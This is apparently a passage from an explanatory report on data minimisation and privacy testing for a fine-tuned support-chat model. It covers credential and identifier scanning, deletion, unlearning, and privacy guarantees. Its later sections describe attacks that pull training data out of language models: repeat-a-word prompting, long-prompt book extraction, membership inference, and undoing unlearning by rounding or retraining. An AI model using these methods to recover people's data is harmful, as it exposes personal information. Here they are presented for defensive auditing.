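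Even a well-behaved curve can extrapolate badly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to small language models and found that the curves predicted well for models up to about ten times larger. For larger models than that, the predictions depended mostly on the curve's floor, and estimates of the floor varied widely between samples of training runs.

The example company could easily make this mistake. Suppose it measured errors of 9% at 2,500 conversations and 7% at 10,000. A curve with a floor of 5% and a curve with no floor can both pass through these points. At 5,000 conversations, the curves differ by a tenth of a point. The company could not detect that difference with a test set of 2,000 questions, where chance typically shifts the result by about 0.6 points. But at 160,000 conversations, the curve without a floor predicts an error of 4.2% instead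 of 5.5%. If the company relied on that curve, it would use four times as many conversations as it should under the one-point rule.

The company does best to extrapolate only one step at a time. At 40,000 conversations, the curve without a floor predicts an error of 5.4%, and a large enough test set would show that the real error is 6%. The company can then refit the curve before deciding on the next step. It also needs to tune the training settings separately at each size. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are especially sensitive to these settings, and a badly tuned small model makes extra data look more valuable than it is. If the company is still unsure, it should stop early, because it can add conversations from its archive later but cannot easily remove them from a trained model.

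### Groups with few records

A model can have a low average error and still perform badly for a small group. Suppose 2% of the example company's conversations are in Portuguese, and the model learns nothing about them from the other 98%. If the same formula applies to each group separately, a training set of 40,000 contains 800 Portuguese conversations, and the error on Portuguese questions is about 12%. Increasing the training set to 160,000 conversations would lower that error to 8.5%, a large improvement for those customers. But the overall average would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, so the company's rule does not account for the improvement.

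The company can solve most of this by drawing a separate curve for each group. To help its Portuguese-speaking customers, it can replace 2,400 of the other conversations with Portuguese ones instead of collecting another 120,000 conversations. This gives it 3,200 in Portuguese and keeps the total at 40,000. The error for everyone else rises by about 0.03 points.

The drawback is that the smaller group gives up more privacy. If 8,000 of the 400,000 eligible conversations are in Portuguese, the company now uses 40% of them, compared with about 9% of the rest. Ganesh and colleagues warn of a similar effect in automatic minimisation, which tends to remove data that resemble the majority and so leaves minorities more exposed. Methods that delete rare values to prevent re-identification have the opposite problem. According to Staab and colleagues, these methods can remove a disproportionate amount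 of data about under-represented groups, and the model may then work less well for those groups.

Separate curves also work only for groups that the company can recognise. It can see what language a customer writes in, but it does not record ethnic origin. It also cannot draw a reliable curve for every individual. Shanmugam and colleagues found that predictions got worse with more data for about 20% of users, but some of this was noise because they had few ratings per person to test against.

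### Fields that an attacker can infer

Removing a field protects people only if its contents cannot be inferred from the other fields. Ganesh and colleagues removed half the data from the images of digits and could still rebuild much of the missing part from general statistics. In the example company's data, a customer's sex may be obvious from the products they discuss, even after the company removes names and titles.

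The company can test for this by attacking its own reduced dataset. It trains a model to guess the missing field from the remaining data, much as Aslam and colleagues did with video, and checks whether the model does better than it would without those data. If it does, the company can coarsen the fields that reveal the missing one or leave out the most revealing conversations. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a real attacker may have a better model or more information about the customers. A few people's details may also be easy to guess even when the average results are good, so the company should check the worst cases too.

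### General-purpose models

The stopping rule relies on measuring a model's error, but a general-purpose model has no single error to measure. It may stop improving at arithmetic while it is still getting better at Portuguese. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. Developers often use the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as a substitute for its performance on tasks. This works reasonably well when the models being compared were trained on the same data. Minimisation changes the data, so two models with the same loss may have different abilities.

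A developer can still choose a list of tasks in advance and draw a curve for each. It can also train smaller models with and without a particular source, such as a forum, and compare them on every task. If leaving the forum out makes no difference, the developer has little reason to keep it. However, Lourie and colleagues caution that such small experiments have limited power to predict how a large model will behave. The forum might also matter for a task that nobody thought to include. These tests can help a developer decide which sources to leave out, but they give little basis for limiting the total amount of data.

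## Removing, replacing and deleting collected data

The example company has settled on 40,000 conversations and dropped the fields it does not need, but the messages still contain whatever customers and staff typed, so it now has to clean the text. It removes credentials first, because a working password is dangerous even when nobody can tell whose conversation it came from. Next it removes names and other identifiers, and then duplicates, since many messages match only once the names are gone. After that, the company can decide whether artificial conversations could replace the real ones, and when to delete every copy.

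### Scanning for credentials

*Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) describes how a credential scanner combines several checks. The scanner uses pattern matching to find keys whose format is fixed by the issuer, such as those of the large cloud providers. For other keys, it measures how random a string looks and flags random-looking strings next to a label such as "apiKey". Without the label check, it would constantly raise false alarms, because web code is full of random-looking file names.

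All of these checks can miss a password that a customer made up. "Biscuit2019" has no fixed format and does not look very random, and a customer who writes "it's Biscuit2019, same as my email" does not label it as a password. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents' sessions, lists passwords, private keys and database connection strings among the blind spots of the recorder's scanner.

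Gorijala ran nine scanners on 194 real credentials from one organisation's web applications. TruffleHog, a widely used free scanner, found 36.6% of them, and SecretSifter, which Gorijala wrote, found 77.8%. All nine missed the same 27. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a small free model that marks personal data and credentials in text. In program code, the model found 96.5% of the credential text, but a quarter of what it marked as credentials was something else. In short artificial sentences, it found 71% of credentials when earlier words indicated what was coming and 36% when they did not.

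If 2% of the example company's conversations contain one working credential each, there are 20,000 credentials in the archive of a million conversations and 800 in the training set.

| Scanner and test | Share found | Left in 40,000 conversations | Left in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed very good scanner | 99% | 8 | 200 |
| Privacy Filter, program code | 96.5% | 28 | 700 |
| SecretSifter, web code | 77.8% | 178 | 4,440 |
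| Privacy Filter, sentences with a cue first | 70.8% | 234 | 5,840 |
| TruffleHog, web code | 36.6% | 507 | 12,680 |
| Privacy Filter, no cue | 36.1% | 511 | 12,780 |

None of these tests used support chats, and the artificial sentences probably come closest. The SecretSifter figure is probably flattering, because Gorijala (2026) acknowledges in a companion paper, *SecretSifter*, having developed several of the tool's rules while knowing which kinds of credential that organisation used. The TruffleHog figure is also uncertain. Both papers report that it found 71 credentials, but one gives this as the result with default settings and the other as the result with six extra rules. On a subset of the credentials, those rules raised the share it found from 7% to 50%, so a scanner that nobody has adapted to the data could do much worse than the table suggests.

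The company can measure how well its scanner works by planting 500 fake credentials, phrased the way customers phrase them, and counting how many the scanner finds. Reading a random sample of conversations after the scan is a weaker check. If the scanner leaves 8 credentials in 40,000 conversations, someone who reads 1,000 conversations has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one. If it leaves 234, that reader would expect to see about six.

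Even a few credentials left in a dataset are too many if one of them gives access to something important. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data about an estimated 3.7% of the world's population.

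For this reason the company should also revoke credentials at their source, so that a copy the scanner missed no longer works. People often neglect this. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, by the security firm GitGuardian, reports that more than 64% of the credentials the firm had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Ayrey's employer and GitGuardian both sell tools for finding credentials, but a simple test of whether a key still works leaves less room for bias than an estimate of risk.

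The example company can cancel its staff's keys and force customers to reset their shop passwords. It cannot change the password to a customer's email account, so it has to warn the customer. It should not test the password by logging in, because that would itself be an intrusion.

Agent traces need a wider scan because agents handle credentials as part of their work, as the breach at Cursor showed. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) examined sessions that real users had published. The researchers recovered 704 sensitive items from the models' hidden reasoning, 64 of which appeared nowhere in the visible chat.

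### Finding names and other identifiers

This step is easier for the example company because it knows who wrote to it. It can take each customer's name, addresses and order numbers from the account and search that customer's conversations for them. It can then use patterns to find other people's email addresses and telephone numbers, but it needs a model that recognises names from the surrounding words to find other people's names.

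Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, tested redaction on 100 artificial résumés containing 900 identifiers in total. Searching for the applicant's known name and for patterns found 800 but missed the other 100, which were all referees' names. Adding a name-recognition model found all 900. However, the referees' names all came from a list of five, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the method finds names in general.

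The filter that de Bourcy and colleagues tested did worse on support messages. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran it on artificial support messages in English. It found 84% of the identifiers, but more than half of what it marked was wrong. Its F1 score, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, was 0.98 for email addresses but only 0.39 for names and 0.30 for postal addresses. Uppala counted a find only if it started and ended at exactly the right character, so some of these failures were partial finds.

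Even a detector that catches a high share of identifiers leaves at least one in many conversations. If each conversation contains three identifiers and the detector misses each one independently, the chance that at least one remains is almost three times the miss rate for a single identifier.

| Share of identifiers found | Conversations with at least one left, of 40,000 |
|---|---|
| 84% | 16,300 |
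| 95% | 5,700 |
| 97.6% | 2,800 |

The lower two rates come from *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026), a study of search data anonymised under the EU's Digital Markets Act. It gives 95% as the usual benchmark for medical notes and calculates that the search data needed 97.6%. The 97.6% figure depends on assumptions about who would attack the data and how, so the example company cannot simply adopt it.

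Detectors also differ in what they miss. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on artificial records in 25 languages. Presidio, a common free tool that relies on patterns and name recognition, found 7% of the most sensitive items, such as health details and dates of birth, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model, found 77%. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, and Claude found 84%.

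*SurrogateShield* (2026) points out that cloud detection services require customers to send them the text, which creates the exposure the customers wanted to avoid. The same problem applies to a language model that runs on somebody else's machines, but the Privacy Filter can run on a laptop.

Some apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as personal data. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled a popular benchmark. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, their new labels left out 59–86% of the items marked in either set. For example, the original labels marked the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 participants agreed with 89% of the labels for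 details that should always be redacted, but with only 48% of the labels that depended on context.

The company therefore has to write its own rules, such as whether a staff member's first name counts as an identifier, and mark a few hundred conversations by hand. It can use some to measure the detector's accuracy and the rest to train it. Uppala found that an older, smaller model outperformed the Privacy Filter after training on about 500 marked examples in English, or about 100 in French, German or Spanish. The company needs to measure accuracy in Portuguese separately. In one test by de Bourcy and colleagues, the filter found 76% of identifiers in Portuguese sentences and 96% in English ones, although it found 93% in another Portuguese test.

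Scanning the cleaned text again can reveal what the first scan missed, but only if the second detector works differently from the first. The company can also search the whole set for every surname in its customer database, then check by hand any matches that are also ordinary words.

### Removing duplicates

Replacing names with placeholders can leave thousands of copies of the same message, such as "Dear PERSON_1, your parcel has left our warehouse". A program can find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each message and comparing the fingerprints. To find near copies, it can split each message into overlapping runs of words and measure how many runs two messages share.

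Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often. Duplicates shared between the training and test sets also make the measured error too low, because the model has been trained on some of the test examples. The company should check the two sets for overlap before it relies on its learning curve.

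This step misses a story that a customer repeats in different words across three chats, and it does nothing about a secret that appears only once. It also helps check the previous step. If 300 copies of a message begin "Dear PERSON_1" and one begins "Dear Oluwaseun", the name detector has missed a name.

### Why pseudonymised text can identify people

Replacing names with codes pseudonymises the data. Data are anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if nobody could identify a person in them by any means reasonably likely to be used. Whether coded data meet that standard depends mostly on what information remains.

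Placeholders can help an attacker. Yashwant and colleagues number theirs so that a model can tell the applicant from a referee, and the example company can do the same for customers and other people, but it should restart the numbering in every conversation. If one customer were PERSON_5178 throughout the set, a thief could collect everything in it that the customer had written. The company also does not need a table linking placeholders to names, so it should not make one.

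In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each user's name with a number. Reporters from *The New York Times* identified one user, a 62-year-old woman in a small Georgia town, from her searches. Support chats can be just as revealing. Suppose a customer in Denmark asks to return a left-handed cello because her twins' school concert has been cancelled. A detector would find no name or number in the message, but many of her neighbours would recognise her from it.

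Language models have made this kind of investigation easy. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models Reddit users' posts and asked them to infer details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

The example company can hire someone to attempt the same thing, which regulators call a motivated intruder test. The tester uses ordinary search tools and a language model to try to identify the customers in 200 cleaned conversations. If the tester identifies four, the full set probably contains about 800 identifiable people. If the tester identifies none, the true share could still be as high as 1.5%, or 600 people. The company can drop the conversations that look most distinctive or make their details less precise, but it should still treat the set as personal data.

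The company can use realistic substitutes instead of placeholders. Replacing "Oluwaseun" with an invented name keeps the text natural and makes it hard for a thief to tell invented names from real ones the detector missed. The company's own reviewers cannot tell them apart either, so they should measure how many names the detector missed before making the substitution.

### When synthetic conversations still describe real people

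The example company plans to generate dialogues from its help pages. These will contain nothing from the archive, because the generator is never given the archive. If the dialogues turn out too unlike real messages, the company might give the generator some real conversations to imitate or fine-tune it on them.

The generator may then repeat a real message word for word, or change the wording but keep the facts, so that the left-handed cello and the twins turn up in a new dialogue. People with unusual problems are the most exposed, because the generator has few similar cases to blend with theirs. In *The Canary's Echo* (2025), Meeus and colleagues showed that an attacker with only a generator's output could often tell whether a particular record had been in its training data.

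The company can search the artificial dialogues for long runs of words that also appear in the archive. This finds copied sentences but not copied facts, so someone also has to read the dialogues that most resemble a single real dialogue. Training the generator with differential privacy would reduce both kinds of copying, though it would usually make the dialogues somewhat worse.

Synthetic data also do not reduce the data needed earlier in the pipeline. Staab and colleagues note in their survey that a generator of this kind needs full records to produce anything. If the company keeps those records alongside the synthetic ones, a thief can steal both.

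### Deletion dates and suppliers' copies

Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. It doesn't specify a number of days, so the example company sets its own dates before it makes the copies.

| Copy | When the company deletes it |
|---|---|
| Raw export | After the cleaned set passes its checks, and within 30 days |
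| Labelling contractor's sample | On delivery of the labels |
| Unused checkpoints | When the company has chosen one to deploy |
| Cleaned training set | 90 days after the model goes live |
| Backups of any of these | 35 days after the original |
| List of the conversation numbers used | When the company retires the model |

If a customer later asks for erasure, the company needs to know whether the model was trained on that customer's messages, and may need to retrain the model without them. The list of conversation numbers in the last row lets the company do both from the support archive, and it reveals far less than a second copy of the text would.

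Scheduled deletion misses copies that nobody recorded, such as a file on an engineer's laptop or a sample attached to a support ticket. GitGuardian traces about 28% of the credential leaks it records to places outside code repositories, including workplace chat and ticketing systems, and training data can easily end up there too. A company can find stray copies by adding a made-up customer with a distinctive name to the export, then searching all its systems for that name after the deletion date.

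The company cannot search its suppliers' systems. Article 28 of the GDPR requires its contract with a supplier that processes data on its behalf to provide for deletion or return of the data when the service ends, unless the law requires the supplier to keep them. Yashwant and colleagues note that text sent to a language model also reaches the provider's systems, application logs and monitoring tools. The contract should therefore cover logs, backups and the supplier's own suppliers, and the company should ask for dated written confirmation of deletion. A supplier may give this confirmation honestly while an old backup survives. If the invented customer has a working email address that appears nowhere else, a message to that address would show that someone had read a copy, but the absence of messages would not prove that every copy was gone.

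### Removing data from a trained model

Deleting a conversation from storage does not change a model already trained on it. During training, each example slightly adjusts many of the model's weights, and later examples adjust the same weights again. No separate part of the model holds the conversation, so it cannot be removed by deleting part of the model.

The dependable method is to train again without the record. This can be very expensive for the developer of a large general-purpose model. The example company only has to start from the unchanged base model and repeat its fine-tuning on the remaining 39,999 conversations. It could collect erasure requests and retrain once a month, if that met the legal deadline for responding. Repeating the fine-tuning would not remove information that came from the base model.

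Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting a trained model's weights until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the record. A common method trains the model to give the unwanted text a low probability while also training it on other text to preserve its abilities. The model then usually stops producing the information when prompted for it, but tests have shown that much of the information can remain in the weights.

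In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues stored unlearned models at lower numerical precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. For unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the share of "forgotten" knowledge the model retained rose from 21% to 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid most of it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts.

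Both attacks require access to the weights, so unlearning may be a reasonable temporary measure for a model that people can reach only through a chat window. It gives little assurance if someone steals the weights. Later methods may do better, but a company that relies on one should test it against rounding and retraining, because a model that still holds the data but refuses to reveal it would pass an ordinary test.

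Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete whole models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, over its use of customers' pictures for facial recognition and its failure to delete the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete both the pictures and the models it had developed with them. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms it had built with data collected from children without their parents' permission. In Europe, the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 states that national authorities may order a developer to erase a model that it trained on unlawfully processed data.

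The American cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether deletion was proportionate. The models were also much narrower than today's general-purpose models. Thousands of other businesses may depend on a general-purpose model, so a regulator might hesitate longer before ordering its deletion. The example company could replace its support model within weeks, which makes such an order easier to justify. It would have to delete the deployed model and every checkpoint, and ask its host to do the same, but it could not recall a copy that had already been stolen.

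## Testing what a trained model reveals about its data

The example company has cleaned its 40,000 conversations, fine-tuned a model on them and set a date for deleting the training set. A model learns mostly from patterns that many examples share, but it also memorises some individual examples, especially repeated ones. If someone later steals the weights, the theft may therefore still be a personal-data breach, because the GDPR's definition includes any breach of security that leads to unauthorised access to personal data. A thief with the weights can see the exact probability the model gives each possible next word, while someone using the chat window usually sees only the answers.

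Staab and colleagues list several attacks that someone could carry out with only the model. Besides membership inference, these include data extraction, which recovers whole training examples, and attribute inference and model inversion, which recover parts of examples or typical examples. The company can try these attacks before a thief does. It knows which conversations it used and can compare them with the 360,000 eligible ones it left out.

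### How much a model can memorise

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation by compression. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the higher the probability it gives a text, the fewer bits anyone with the model needs to encode that text. The researchers trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so any saving in bits had to come from memorisation. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers), even when the researchers added more strings. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this figure alongside an earlier estimate of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter.

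Companies often fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found that adapters on a small model store 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. They estimate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at least 10 megabytes. The example company's 40,000 conversations, at 300 words each, come to about 72 megabytes of text. A strong language model could compress that to roughly 9 megabytes, so the adapter has room for nearly all of the conversations.

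Choosing a smaller adapter would not protect short secrets. One of the smallest adapters that Tan and colleagues attached to a commercially released model stored about 1.2 million bits, enough for more than 40,000 eight-digit numbers. But ordinary fine-tuning uses much less than the full capacity. An adapter they trained on 2,000 addition problems stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems.

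### Planted markers

A company can test how much its model memorises by adding random codes, which researchers call canaries, to some training examples. It repeats some codes more often than others and keeps a second list of codes that it never trains on. After training, it checks whether the model gives the planted codes a higher probability than the unused ones. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a score for this, based on how high a planted code ranks among all the codes the company could have chosen.

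Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, as the answers to questions about invented users. They trained the model on the training set three times. The last column below converts the bits the model had not learned into rough odds that it gives the right number when asked the exact question.

| Times the number appears in the training set | Bits stored, of 26.4 | Rough odds on one try |
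|---|---|---|
| Never (a random guess) | 0 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

A number that the company's filters miss is therefore fairly safe in this setting if it appears only once, but not if a customer repeats it in four conversations.

How much a model stores also depends on the training method. Those results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains directly on the correct answers. Tan and colleagues also used GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning that rewards the model when its own answers are correct. With GRPO, the model stored none of the planted numbers, because it never guessed an eight-digit number correctly and so was never rewarded for one. It did store about 57 bits specific to the addition problems, whose answers it could often produce already.

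Markers give a clean measurement because the company controls both lists of codes, but they only measure memorisation of text like the markers. A test with random numbers is weak evidence of whether the model memorised a story about a left-handed cello and a cancelled school concert. The company also has to plant the markers before training, so it cannot use this test on a base model that someone else has already trained.

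### Extraction by prompting

For real training text, the standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checks whether it continues with the next 50. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered about 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some with names and contact details. A follow-up study found that more text can be extracted when the model is larger, the text is repeated in the training data, or the prompt is longer. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, which eventually made it output other text, including thousands of passages from its training data.

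The early tests usually took the model's most probable token at each step and counted only exact matches. Both choices miss memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which one model had a 14% chance of continuing a passage exactly. Choosing the most probable token at each step produced a slightly different continuation, so the usual test would record a failure. Counting three nearly identical continuations together raised the chance to at least 36%. Across a sample of Wikipedia text, counting near matches raised the share of passages that an attacker could extract from the model OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

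Anyone with the weights and the text can calculate the chance that a model will reproduce a passage exactly by running the text through it once and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. Even if each token in a 50-token passage has a 90% chance, the whole passage has only about a 0.5% chance. The chance of a near match is harder to calculate because there are too many possible near matches to list. Estimating a small risk reliably by sampling can take about 100,000 answers per passage. Cooper and colleagues' search method gives a guaranteed minimum for the risk with about as much computation as generating 20 answers.

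Average extraction rates can hide extreme cases. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books by moving a 100-token window through each book. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in the large collection the books came from. It had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book, but very little of most of the other books. When the researchers prompted it with the opening of the *Harry Potter* book, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it keep extending its own output, it reproduced the entire book almost word for word.

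Longer prompts can also reveal more of a single text. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. An attacker who already has most of a customer's message might recover the rest, even if the company's test with short prompts found nothing.

A model can predict text it has never seen, so a match is not always evidence of memorisation. Morris and colleagues trained models on text without duplicates and found that, with enough training data, the extraction rate fell to almost exactly the rate for unseen text. The book study by Cooper and colleagues therefore included controls. On a novel published after Llama's training ended, their method found only the copyright notice and popular quotations. The example company needs a similar comparison, since its model could easily predict "your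 parcel has left our warehouse" without memorising any particular conversation.

Failing to extract training data from a model is weaker evidence than succeeding, especially when the tester has only a chat window. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), the usual test is generally ineffective on commercial chatbots because their developers train them to hold a conversation instead of continuing a text. The chatbots still memorise training data, so a tester who fails to extract any this way has learned little about what a thief could extract from the weights.

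### Membership inference

An attacker may learn very little or a great deal from membership inference. Knowing that someone once wrote to an online shop is rarely useful, but if a clinic trained a model only on patients with one disease, membership in the training data reveals a person's diagnosis.

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on a text. A model usually predicts its training examples slightly better than similar texts it wasn't trained on, so the attacker guesses that any text with a loss below some cut-off was in the training set. But some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. Stronger attacks correct for this by training many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and comparing the target model's loss with theirs.

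In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran one of the strongest membership inference attacks on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained more than 4,000 reference models and used 128 of them in each main attack. They scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unused one, where 0.5 is guessing. When the models had trained once on an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Training a small model twice on half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Some earlier studies had reported about 0.8, but they took their unused texts from after the model's training period, so the attacks may have been detecting the date of the text.

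Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction. In some experiments by Morris and colleagues, a membership attack scored 0.97 out of 1 on a model from which they could extract nothing. A company that runs only one of these tests can therefore miss what the other would find.

Morris and colleagues also predict that loss-based attacks will fail on average for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, as most large models are. The example company should not rely on that prediction. Its 40,000 conversations contain about 16 million tokens, less than half a token for each of the adapter's 40 million parameters, and it may train on them several times. Neither study tested fine-tuning, but both suggest that small datasets and repeated training make membership easier to infer.

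An attack can work well in a laboratory and still be wrong about most of the records it flags. Suppose a thief has a company's model weights and 4,040,000 support messages stolen from a chat supplier that serves many shops, and wants to find the 40,000 messages that were in the training set. The attack flags 5% of the messages that were used (its true-positive rate) and 0.1% of those that were not (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 2,000 messages correctly and 4,000 wrongly.

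| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Not in the training set | 4,000,000 | 4,000 |

Only a third of the 6,000 accusations are right, and the attack misses 38,000 of the messages that were used. If the thief had started with equal numbers of used and unused messages, as many laboratory tests do, the same attack would have made 2,000 correct accusations and 40 wrong ones. The share of accusations that are right depends on the starting odds that a message was used. A flag multiplies those odds by 50, which is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, so here they rise from 1:100 to 50:100. A thief with another reason to suspect that a particular customer's message was in the set would start with better odds and could be nearly certain after a flag.

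An attack may be close to guessing for most people but still reliably identify a few, and those few matter most. The company should therefore report how many members the attack finds at a low false-positive rate, as well as the AUC.

### Differential privacy

All of these tests depend on the tester's choice of attack, and a better attack may appear later. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack could achieve. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

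P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a δ well below 1 divided by the number of people in the data. It also notes that later processing cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again, so the guarantee still applies after someone steals the weights. Each model trained on the same records adds to the total privacy loss, which a company that retrains every month has to track.

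For membership inference, the bound limits the true-positive rate to e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so the thief's attack could flag at most 0.74% of the messages used instead of 5%. At that limit, it would make about 296 correct accusations and 4,000 wrong ones, so only 7% would be right. With ε = 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, and the bound no longer prevents the attack from finding nearly every member. Real attacks usually achieve much less than the bound allows, so training with ε = 8 may still help, but the company would need other tests to show that it did.

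Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing each training step. In ordinary training, the computer works out how each example would adjust the weights, averages these adjustments over a batch of examples and applies the average. Private training adds two operations:

- It clips each example's adjustment, shrinking any that exceeds a fixed size C, so that no single example can have a large effect.
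- It adds random noise to the sum of the clipped adjustments before averaging, in proportion to C, so that nobody can tell from the result whether a given example was there.

A calculation called a privacy accountant adds up the effect of all the steps to give the final ε and δ. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the clipping threshold and the amount of noise as the settings that control the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

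Noise does less damage when the computer averages over more examples. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's technical report on a model of the same name, describes batches of about 518,000 text sequences. That is almost 13 times as many as in the example company's whole training set. Differential privacy therefore conflicts to some extent with minimisation, because a smaller training set requires more noise relative to what the model can learn.

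### What private training costs in accuracy

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has 1 billion parameters and a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google tested it on about a million training passages and detected no exact or approximate memorisation, but did detect memorisation in every Gemma model it had trained without differential privacy.

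The model is much less accurate than an ordinary model of its size. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) also measured how often the model's factual claims are true. They had several models write encyclopedia articles, used another model to split each article into claims, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The last two rows below give the share of claims that were correct, and the other rows give Google's results on standard tests.

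| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from other improvements in Gemma 3. But Ramesh and colleagues also tested an ordinary Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma. It was about as accurate as Gemma 3, though it has twice as many parameters as Gemma 3 or VaultGemma.

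When Ramesh and colleagues published their study in September 2026, no larger successor had replaced VaultGemma as the usual example. Google has since moved towards private fine-tuning, which McKenna, Andrew and colleagues discuss in their conference talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026). Private fine-tuning is closer to what the example company needs, but it would protect only the conversations used in fine-tuning. Google warns in its report that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because the base model may already have memorised other people's data.

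Private fine-tuning can also reduce how much a model learns. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on articles about AI products that did not exist when its developers trained it. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, and private fine-tuning with ε = 16 raised it to 33.8%. The stricter setting of ε = 8 removed the whole benefit, leaving 31.6% correct, though the small drop below the starting point may be chance. In a separate experiment with invented facts, a small model learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even when each one appeared 60 times in every pass through the data.

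The example company might lose less, because its model mostly needs to learn what thousands of conversations have in common, such as how to explain a late parcel. The company can also give the model the returns policy to read when a customer asks, so the model doesn't need to memorise it. The loss would mainly affect answers to rare questions, which are already the model's worst.

### What counts as one record

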